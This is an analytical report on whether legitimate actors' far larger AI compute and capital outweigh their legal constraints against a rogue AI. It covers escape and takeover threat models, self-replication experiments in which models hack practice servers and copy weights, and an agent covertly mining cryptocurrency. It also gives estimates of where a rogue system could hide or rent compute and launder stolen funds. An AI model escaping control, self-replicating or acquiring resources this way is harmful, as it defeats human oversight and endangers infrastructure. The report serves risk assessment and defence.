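# Whether legitimate actors' larger share of compute and resources makes up for their handicaps against a rogue AI

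## The argument and the terms it uses

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts for its own ends, outside the control of any person or institution entitled to direct it. Researchers who worry about such systems often picture one that has copied itself out of the company that built it and now runs on a few thousand specialized chips, some rented under false names and some hacked. Its opponents own millions of such chips, the buildings and power supplies that keep them running, and the money to buy more. But unlike the rogue AI, they need permission to act. A security team needs its lawyers' consent, a police force needs a warrant, and a government that wants to seize a server abroad needs another government's help. The question is whether their greater resources make up for these constraints.

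Legitimate actors are the companies, governments and other institutions that hold and use AI resources lawfully, and the AI systems working under their authority. The offset argument is that their greater resources make up for their handicaps against a rogue AI.

Versions of this argument go back at least to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when Sam Altman, one of the founders, compared it to how a mostly decent population contains its criminals. According to Elektor, Altman expected a large number of AIs to keep the few harmful ones in check, and thought this much likelier than a single AI overpowering all the rest. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, tied the idea to computing power in 2024. TIME reported his argument that governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. Zuckerberg repeated the point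 in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that defenders will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" and will sometimes have better models too.

Zuckerberg was talking about people who misuse AI. A rogue AI is a considerably different case because, unlike a human criminal, it could make ten thousand copies of itself overnight. News reports also use "rogue" more loosely. According to Goncalves De Oliviera's *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, the 2026 incidents called rogue, which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, arose in controlled safety evaluations. A model is not yet a rogue AI in the full sense if its developer can still end the test.

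### Compute, weights and the H100-equivalent

Compute is computing power, here mainly that of chips suited to AI, which perform many calculations at once. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission wrote for lawmakers, gives the standard distinction between its two uses, training and inference. In training, a model learns from huge collections of text, images or other data. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. A developer uses training compute once to produce a model, and whoever runs the model needs inference compute every time.

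Training an AI model can take vastly more compute than running a copy of it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, starts from a published forecast of what it would take to build an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Based on that forecast, the machines that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Whoever can train such a model can therefore also run a vast workforce of copies, and someone with far fewer machines can still run some if they have the weights.

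A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Developers of closed models keep the file on servers they control and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the file. A rogue AI would both escape and multiply by copying its weights to new machines.

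Because chips differ in speed, the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is about 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's newer GB200 is 2.53. These figures compare only peak speeds and don't account for how well the chips are connected. A thousand H100s scattered across hacked machines count the same as a thousand in one room, although those in one room would be much more useful for training. A rogue AI's fleet may therefore be weaker than its size in H100e suggests.

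### Three illustrative fleets

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, fewer were operating at that date. If chips go into service one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100e were operating, and if the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were. The working figure for the legitimate actors' stock is 16 million. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest cloud and data center companies, known as hyperscalers, own roughly 71% of that stock.

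The rogue AI has a stock of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100e, depending on the scenario. The resource ratio is the legitimate actors' stock divided by the rogue AI's.

| Rogue fleet (H100e) | Ratio to 16 million | Ratio to 12 million | Power draw if all are H100s | Time to perform 5×10²⁶ operations at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 to 1 | 12,000 to 1 | 1.5 MW | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1,600 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 | 15 MW | 9.6 months |
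| 100,000 | 160 to 1 | 120 to 1 | 145 MW | 29 days |

The last column shows how long each fleet would take, at peak speed, to train Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this training took about 5×10²⁶ operations, which the whole world stock could perform in under four and a half hours. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so all these times are too short, but the proportions between them hold. 100,000 H100e is about what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, and a third of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centers in Memphis. The middle fleet is less than half the size of JUPITER, a German supercomputer that Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* lists with 23,536 chips of the H100's generation.

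The three fleet sizes are assumptions, not forecasts. Writers who have imagined an escape in detail disagree wildly about its scale. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares four such stories without judging which is most plausible. In one, weak AI agents spread as malware and become one nuisance among many; in another, the escaped system takes over a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux operating system. The three fleets span two orders of magnitude, wide enough to show which conclusions depend on the size of the rogue. The figure of 16 million for the world stock is already out of date, and the change favors the defenders. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

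### What holds the defenders back

A defender handicap is any rule, approval step, legal limit or duty of care that slows or restricts legitimate actors but not a rogue AI, which can break into servers, spend stolen money and deceive people. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what the law would allow each kind of defender. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options on anyone else's. Police can act only after an AI has broken a law, and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but it must follow the law of war and risks starting a conflict. Stopping an AI against its owner's wishes takes further authority, and the owner may sincerely believe that the system is harmless. Inside each organization, managers and lawyers have to approve drastic steps. Defenders also have a duty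 to avoid collateral harm, since a cloud company that shuts down a data center to stop one customer may cut off a hospital that rents machines there. People may not trust even a well-behaved AI enough to let it act for them, which is one of the obstacles described in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022).

Supporters of the offset argument accept all of this. They can add that lawfulness has its own advantages. According to the same forum post, a defensive AI may have access to money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

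### The five premises

Put in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Legitimate actors hold far more of the relevant resources than the rogue AI does.
2. More resources yield more capability (better models) or more labor (more copies at work).
3. Legitimate actors can bring these resources to bear in time.
4. The advantage lasts.
5. An advantage of that size outweighs slower, rule-bound action.

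Therefore the legitimate actors prevail, in some sense of "prevail" that still needs fixing.

The count in Premise 1 depends on whose side the defenders' own AI systems are on. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments with AI would balance one another, and answers that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that humans do not and are willing to coordinate. The relevant comparison is then between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. If a tenth of the 16 million H100e runs systems that side with the rogue, the ratio drops to about 9 to 1, almost regardless of whether the rogue's original fleet was 1,000 chips or 100,000.

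The direction of premise 2 is well supported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research that more computing power still improves what models can do, whether developers use it for training or for generating answers. This finding does not establish how much better a defender with 1,600 times the compute would be.

Premise 3 is about time. Most of the world's AI chips are busy serving customers, training models or choosing advertisements. Mobilizable compute is the part that legitimate actors could redirect to defense within a stated time. If it is 1% of the stock on the first day, the defenders have 160,000 H100e, and their advantage over the largest rogue fleet is 1.6 to 1 instead of 160 to 1. The amount also depends on whether the owners are willing to help. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, responded in TIME to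 Zuckerberg's 2024 argument by objecting that not all large actors are benevolent. Even a harmless company may see no reason to interrupt its business for an emergency that affects someone else.

The worry about premise 4 is that the advantage can also shrink after the contest begins. One measure of this danger is the rogue fleet's doubling time, which is how long it takes to double in size. A fleet of 1,000 would match a constant stock of 16 million after 14 doublings, and a fleet of 100,000 would match it after a little over seven. That would take about 14 months and seven months respectively if the fleet doubles every month, or two weeks and one week if it doubles every day.

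Gains in efficiency have the same effect as more chips. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay concedes that a self-improving AI could in theory find ways to get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. The passage concerns an AI inside a laboratory, but the arithmetic is the same for one that has escaped. A hundredfold gain would cut the defenders' 160-to-1 advantage to 1.6 to 1, unless they found or copied the same improvements. The defenders' handicaps also multiply, so if the rogue is 100 times as efficient and they can mobilize only 1% of their compute, the largest rogue fleet is ahead by more than 60 to 1.

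Counting chips cannot settle premise 5. The strongest related claim is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that whoever holds most of the resources can copy any plan open to a rival and so keep a matching share of influence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, replying to Zuckerberg's essay in Fortune (2026), doubted that anyone could control something so much smarter, and called on governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises a different objection, the "single domain theorem", which says that if the attacker can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover, such as making an extremely deadly pathogen, then strength in every other domain does not help the defenders. This is true more or less by definition, so the open question is whether such a domain exists and whether the defenders' resources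 could close it off.

### Three meanings of "prevail"

The conclusion could be any of three claims:

- Prevention: the defenders prevent all serious harm.
- Control: serious harm may happen, but governments and infrastructure stay in the defenders' hands throughout.
- Eventual victory: the defenders win in the end, at high cost, perhaps after losing control of a great deal for a while.

Prevention entails control, because losing control would itself be a serious harm. Control does not quite entail eventual victory, because a rogue AI could survive for years in neglected parts of the internet, as some computer viruses do, without ever threatening a government. The opposite of eventual victory is what Karnofsky calls "defeat", in which an AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity.

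The same ratio can support one of these claims and not another. Suppose the rogue AI with the fleet of 10,000 H100e, at a ratio of 1,600 to 1, releases a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, and this one wipes their data. The worm does most of its damage in a day, but the defenders need two days to agree on a response. They then use their larger resources to patch the hole, restore the backups and trace the fleet. They have failed to prevent the damage but have kept control. Something like this has happened without any AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from two worms of 2017 at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, and no government lost control of its country to either of them.

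With the same fleet and ratio, the rogue AI might instead spend a year hidden in the control systems of power grids before it acts. The defenders may then lose the use of those grids for months and win only by replacing the equipment piece by piece, which is eventual victory without control. If the rogue AI has a sufficiently deadly pathogen instead, even eventual victory is in doubt. The ratio is 1,600 to 1 in every case, but the cases differ in how fast the harm comes and whether anyone can undo it.

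Altman's comparison with crime gives some support to claims of control but none to claims of prevention, because societies have far more police than master criminals and still suffer serious crimes every day.

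## How much compute and capital legitimate actors hold

The first of the five premises, that legitimate actors hold far more of the relevant resources than a rogue AI, is the easiest to check against numbers. But nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, and most of the available figures are estimates that Epoch AI derives from company accounts.

### How to count chips that nobody reports

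Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue but seldom how many chips of each kind it sold. For *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, which was $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models, partly using the company's remarks to investors, and converts it to chip counts with estimated prices. For Google's own chips (TPUs) and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei, it relies more on suppliers' accounts, analysts and press reports. Most of the resulting 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the median. The Nvidia estimates are the most certain, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain.

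Estimating who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI compares those shares with what the companies spend. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had held through 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while the company was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

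CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, allows a better test. It disclosed 850 MW of data center power capacity at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI infers that it had about 781,000 H100e in operation. At typical rental prices, a fleet growing to that size would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

### Sold, operating, owned and used

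About 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating if installation takes one quarter. A longer delay gives the lower figure of 12 million. CoreWeave's experience fits the shorter delay better. The company reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and needed only weeks by late 2025. But Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, often to a company that assembles servers, and any time the chip spends there adds to the delay, so 12 million is still possible.

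Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that controls it, loosely defined, and does not try to untangle joint ventures or debts. On that basis, the five hyperscalers' share of all compute sold rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter, or 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the same 71% estimate under the headline "over two-thirds". The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips alone is about 60%. Their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon own essentially all the chips of their own design.

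The companies that build the best-known models often own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Chips can also change users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives separate estimates of what the five leading developers use for research, training and inference. It uses the name SpaceXAI for xAI, which has merged with SpaceX.

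| Developer | Use in December 2025, median (H100e) | 90% interval | Ratio to a rogue fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 to 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 12 to 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10 to 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6 to 1 |

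The figure for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosure that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 GW. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between the AI lab and other uses, such as choosing advertisements or, in Google's case, renting to cloud customers.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add up to another 5% or so of the world total. The five therefore probably, but not certainly, use less than half. If only 12 million H100e were in operation, the medians alone would come to 51%. If all five were at the top of their intervals, they would use 8.8 million, or 55% of the 16 million, though it would be surprising if every estimate were that far off in the same direction.

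Most of the world's AI compute is therefore probably held outside the few companies that know frontier models best. Smaller developers and firms that run open-weight models use some of it, and a great deal goes to recommending videos and advertisements. All of it counts toward the 16 million, but it is unclear how much could be used for defense. A single developer acting alone would have a far smaller advantage than the world total suggests, though it would still outnumber the largest of the three rogue fleets by between 6 and 17 to 1.

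### Growth in 2026

These figures are now almost a year old. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An older Epoch AI figure, 3.3-fold a year, is for the total stock rather than new sales, and it includes the 2023 surge because it goes back to 2022.

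At these rates, the total stock would reach roughly 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million, so sales that year were about 13 million, and 2.5-fold growth would bring sales in 2026 to about 33 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the whole stock grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, which would give almost the same total. With a quarter allowed for installation, about 40 million would be operating at the end of 2026. The ratio to a rogue fleet of 100,000 would then rise from 160 to 1 to about 400 to 1, if that fleet stayed the same size.

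Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. The largest rogue fleet has less compute than Broadcom shipped every five days that quarter.

Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents than their peak speeds suggest. Using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a rogue AI could get only older chips, it would be further behind than its H100e count implies.

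### The money behind the chips

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditures rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of its spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

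Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. The largest rogue fleet would draw about 145 MW, so a data center for it would cost about $6 billion at that price, less than 1% of the five companies' forecast spending for 2026. A rogue AI would presumably rent or steal its machines instead of building a data center, but it could hardly build as much as its opponents.

Companies are also committing money years ahead. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) puts the data center leases signed between January and October 2026 at $1.3 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

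None of this is a war chest. Money promised to builders, landlords and chipmakers is not available for an emergency, and there is less spare cash than the totals suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has the five companies' capital spending on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They cover the difference with leases, joint ventures and private loans, and lenders might well pull back in the middle of a crisis in which a rogue AI was attacking data centers. (Governments could still tax and borrow.)

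The spending is better evidence of how much compute legitimate actors will have in a year or two. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 GW of data centers under construction. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had forecast 43 GW of new capacity for 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner thought a figure of about 25 GW was more likely. Even 25 GW is 13 times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

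### The United States, China and everyone else

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. These shares come largely from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

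A count by owner gives China even less, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings China to about 1.7 million H100e, or nearly 9% of all compute sold, which is close to the customs figure.

For this argument, all this compute can count as one defender's without a joint command, as long as each government fights the rogue AI on its own territory and none of them helps it. If the 16 million operating H100e divide in the same proportions, the American share is about 11.5 million, which alone is 115 times the largest rogue fleet. China's share is about 1.6 million, or 16 times that fleet.

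Adding up legitimate actors' compute overstates the defenders' advantage if a state shelters the rogue AI, perhaps because it hopes to use the AI or thinks the warnings are a rival's trick. If all of China's compute worked for the rogue AI, the effect would be about the same as a tenth of the defenders' own systems defecting. The case more likely to matter in practice is a rogue AI that settles in a country with few chips of its own and a government that refuses outside help. The world total is then of limited use, because the defenders with most of the compute have no authority over the machines they need to reach.

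Compute inside one country doesn't necessarily belong to one defender. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one, and considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. The objection has some force, because China's 1.7 million H100 equivalents, if pooled, would roughly equal what OpenAI, the largest American user, had at the end of 2025.

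### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI covers dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers. It excludes chips from minor manufacturers, the graphics cards in home computers, which can run smaller models, and older hardware, since its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Most of these omissions make the world stock look too small. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or been retired, which makes the stock look too large, but sales are growing so fast that old chips are a small part of the total.

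Analysts may also know that a chip exists without knowing where it is. About a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully break down, including dozens of small cloud companies. Chinese clusters are even harder to track. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on them as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

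These gaps are small relative to a stock of 16 million H100e, but they matter a great deal to anyone trying to find a rogue AI. The lowest estimate of the compute smuggled into China is almost three times the largest rogue fleet, and the highest is more than a million H100e above the lowest, so a fleet of 100,000 could go unnoticed within that uncertainty.

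## Computing power and money a rogue system could reach

A rogue AI can get computing power by taking over other people's machines or by renting machines under a false name. Nobody tracks how much it could reach, so most of the figures below are rough and several rest on assumptions.

| Pool | Rough size | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics cards | 5 million H100e at peak speed | Small memory, home internet connections, owners who notice |
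| Botnets of TV boxes and routers | 2 million devices, worth about 40 H100s | Tiny memory, extreme slowness |
| Cryptojacked computers | 500,000 computers, worth perhaps 100 H100s | Few AI chips |
| Hijacked AI servers | 16,000 H100e if one chip in a thousand is open to attack | Owners who watch expensive machines |
| Small clouds, some with weak customer checks | At most 2.7 million H100e | Price, spare capacity, payment |
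| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | Owners who already use them |

### Why home devices add up to so little

A botnet is a network of hacked devices that obey one controller. One botnet, Kimwolf, had more than 2 million devices at its peak, most of them cheap Android TV boxes and routers. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) linked 15 such TV boxes and ran a model with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers) across them. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a thousand-word answer takes about an hour, and a million-token job for an AI agent would take a month.

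According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers scaled the result up to a botnet the size of Kimwolf. Its 2 million devices could run 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100s. At the speed of the 15 boxes, the total would be only 52,000 tokens a second, or about 26 H100s. By the higher estimate, one H100 produces as much as about 50,000 TV boxes. Matching the smallest of the three rogue fleets would take 50 million boxes, and matching 20,000 H100s would take a billion.

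The boxes are slow partly because they work one at a time. None has enough memory for the whole model, so each holds two of its layers, which are successive stages of the calculation. A token has to pass through all 15 boxes before the next token can start, and 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) points out that most of the time is spent waiting. The idle boxes could work on other conversations, but each conversation needs its own memory, and no conversation would go any faster.

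Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has about a third of an H100's peak speed but only 24 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. If 100 million gaming cards are in use and the average one has a twentieth of an H100's peak speed (both figures are guesses), they add up to 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), nearly a third of the operating stock of AI chips. A rogue AI that took over 1% of them, or a million home computers, would in theory have 50,000 H100e.

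A rogue AI could not do with gaming cards in people's homes what the owner of 50,000 H100s can do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate that some frontier models have more than 5 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model take up 2.5 terabytes. They just fit on 32 H100s, or four ordinary servers in the same room. On gaming cards with 8 GB each, the model would need more than 300 cards in 300 different homes. If passing the work from one home to the next takes a twentieth of a second, each token takes about 16 seconds, not counting the calculation itself, and a million-token job takes about six months.

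Training is harder still, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inside an H100 server they do this at up to 900 GB a second, 360,000 times faster than a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Some training methods need less communication, but they would have to reduce it by a large factor to make up for this difference.

Summed peak speed is a fairer measure for models that fit on a single card, because they can run without other machines. A million gaming cards could run a great many of them. But such models are much less capable, and those that fit on the cheapest hardware are barely usable. Saxton gave a model with 1 billion parameters three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

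Owners may also notice a rogue system running on their computers. An RTX 4090 at full load draws up to 450 watts, so its owner will probably hear the fans and find that games run badly. Many people also switch their computers off at night. A TV box is a better hiding place because it is always on and hardly anyone checks it.

Cryptojacking is the secret use of other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, recount that researchers at Alibaba were surprised to find one of their AI agents opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without instructions. In 2018, the security company Proofpoint counted about 526,000 infected computers in one mining botnet, Smominru. Many kinds of mining run on ordinary processors and let every machine work alone, so a computer worth hijacking for mining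 may be nearly useless for running a large model. Even if each of Smominru's machines could do the work of ten TV boxes, all of them together would do the work of only about 100 H100s.

### Chips in data centers

A server with eight H100s can do the work of 400,000 TV boxes, so a rogue AI that wants to think fast would target AI servers first. We don't know how many are vulnerable. If one chip in a thousand were, that would be 16,000 H100e, more than the middle rogue fleet. One in ten thousand would be 1,600 H100e. Owners pay a great deal for these machines and usually track how busy they are, so it would be difficult to occupy them for long. A rogue AI might do better on servers that a university or a failing startup no longer monitors closely.

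Small cloud companies are the largest pool after gaming cards. Epoch AI cannot fully assign a quarter of Nvidia's compute to owners. If small cloud companies owned that whole quarter, and Nvidia chips make up two-thirds of the 16 million H100e in operation, they would have about 2.7 million H100e. That is the most a rogue AI could reach in this pool, and it could probably reach much less, because many of these companies check their customers and most of their chips already have a paying user.

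The chips smuggled into China are in a similar position, since whoever took the legal risk of getting them presumably keeps them busy. They do have one attraction for a rogue AI, which is that their owner has good reason not to report an intruder.

### Tests of self-replication

How much computing power and money a rogue AI could take depends on whether it can break into machines and set itself up on them without help. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the separate steps of replication. They concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself, although the models managed many of the steps and were improving rapidly. In 2026, three groups reported AI systems that completed the whole sequence, but under conditions much easier than those on the real internet.

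The research group Palisade had models attack practice servers and install a working copy of an open-weight model on them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single A100 (the generation before the H100), copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. A larger Qwen model, which needs two H100s, succeeded in 9 of 47. These counts exclude refusals, and the larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

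Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts to install Qwen's weights, compared with 2 of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both models used Qwen's weights because Claude models have no access to their own. In one run without human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one common type of flaw, no defenses, and a chip big enough for the model. They had also put the next target within reach at every step, so the AI never had to search the internet for a machine worth attacking. The speed of that run is therefore weak evidence of how fast a rogue AI would spread outside a laboratory.

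In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly objects that sending 100 GB to every new host would attract attention. This seems right for homes and most offices, where the upload would take 11 hours at 20 megabits a second. The objection is weaker for AI servers, which routinely send and receive files of that size. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending them from the previous machine.

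A team led from the University of Toronto built a prototype worm that uses the chips of the computers it infects to plan further attacks. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the worm runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100. It detected flaws about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those it detected, and copied itself in 88% of those cases, so the full sequence succeeded about 37% of the time. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying. The 37% rate understates the risk to a computer, because other copies can try again where one has failed.

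Zhou and Freeman's tests involved much weaker hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a small model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. In a simulated network of eight Android devices, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread a working AI model to all eight devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other.

However, GLM-5.2 is far too large for such devices, so it installed an older model with 8 billion parameters on them. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Notes from their predecessors raised the success rate for the setup step from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. 量子位 reports that advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model could not come up with useful questions.

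Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and think small self-replicating models could follow soon after, with a doubling time of days. If the doubling time were three days, one infected device would grow into a botnet the size of Kimwolf in about two months, with the computing power of 40 H100s.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, dismissed the study on X. According to Nolan, he objected that Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target devices required no password. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. They call the results on the simulated network an upper bound and write that there is no full rogue replicator yet.

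Kurtzer is right about what the experiment proved, but the missing password is the least important of these points. Kimwolf reached 2 million devices without one of these models, so there are plenty of insecure devices to infect. But nobody has demonstrated a model that is small enough to run on them and capable enough to do every step.

The defenses are fairly ordinary: internet providers could notice a TV box that keeps sending gigabytes of data, and Britain has banned weak default passwords on new devices. The worm dies out if each infected device infects fewer than one other on average. However, ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". They would be a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but would hardly change the ratio of legitimate to rogue resources.

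### What stolen money would rent

Renting avoids most of these technical problems, since the machines are fast and well connected, and the provider maintains them. The difficulty is paying for them. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complained that fears of self-replicating AI rarely come with any economic analysis.

Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says $250,000 a year is 15 times the current spot price of an H100 (the price of renting one for immediate use). That implies a spot price of about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour. At that price, the three rogue fleets would cost about $17 million, $167 million and $1.7 billion a year.

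In the largest recent theft, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. A rogue AI that stole as much would have enough money to rent 378,000 H100s for a year, or the largest rogue fleet for almost four years.

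The stolen money would buy 378,000 H100s only if the thief could spend all of it at the market price. That is more chips than Colossus 1 contains. An order that large would push up the price, and every supplier would want to know who was behind it.

The thief also has to turn the cryptocurrency into something a supplier will accept. Bitcoin payments are irreversible but publicly visible. Marino and Juels explain that the exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money are points of control, because governments can require them to identify their customers. Issuers of stablecoins, which keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze coins. The thief can get around these controls by using lax exchanges or mixers, which hide where coins came from, but this takes time and a share of the money, and the thief may lose the rest to a freeze along the way.

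If a rogue AI kept 30% of the $6.3 billion and paid double the market price to suppliers who ask no questions, it could rent about 57,000 H100s for a year. The 30% and the doubled price are both made up, and keeping only 5% would reduce the total to under 10,000. Laundering on this scale would probably take months, so very little of the money would help in the first days of a crisis.

Prices may also rise above $1.90. Patel expects compute to become much more expensive as AI improves, because a chip that can do a software engineer's job should rent for about an engineer's pay. At $250,000 per chip per year, the whole $6.3 billion would rent only about 25,000 H100s for a year.

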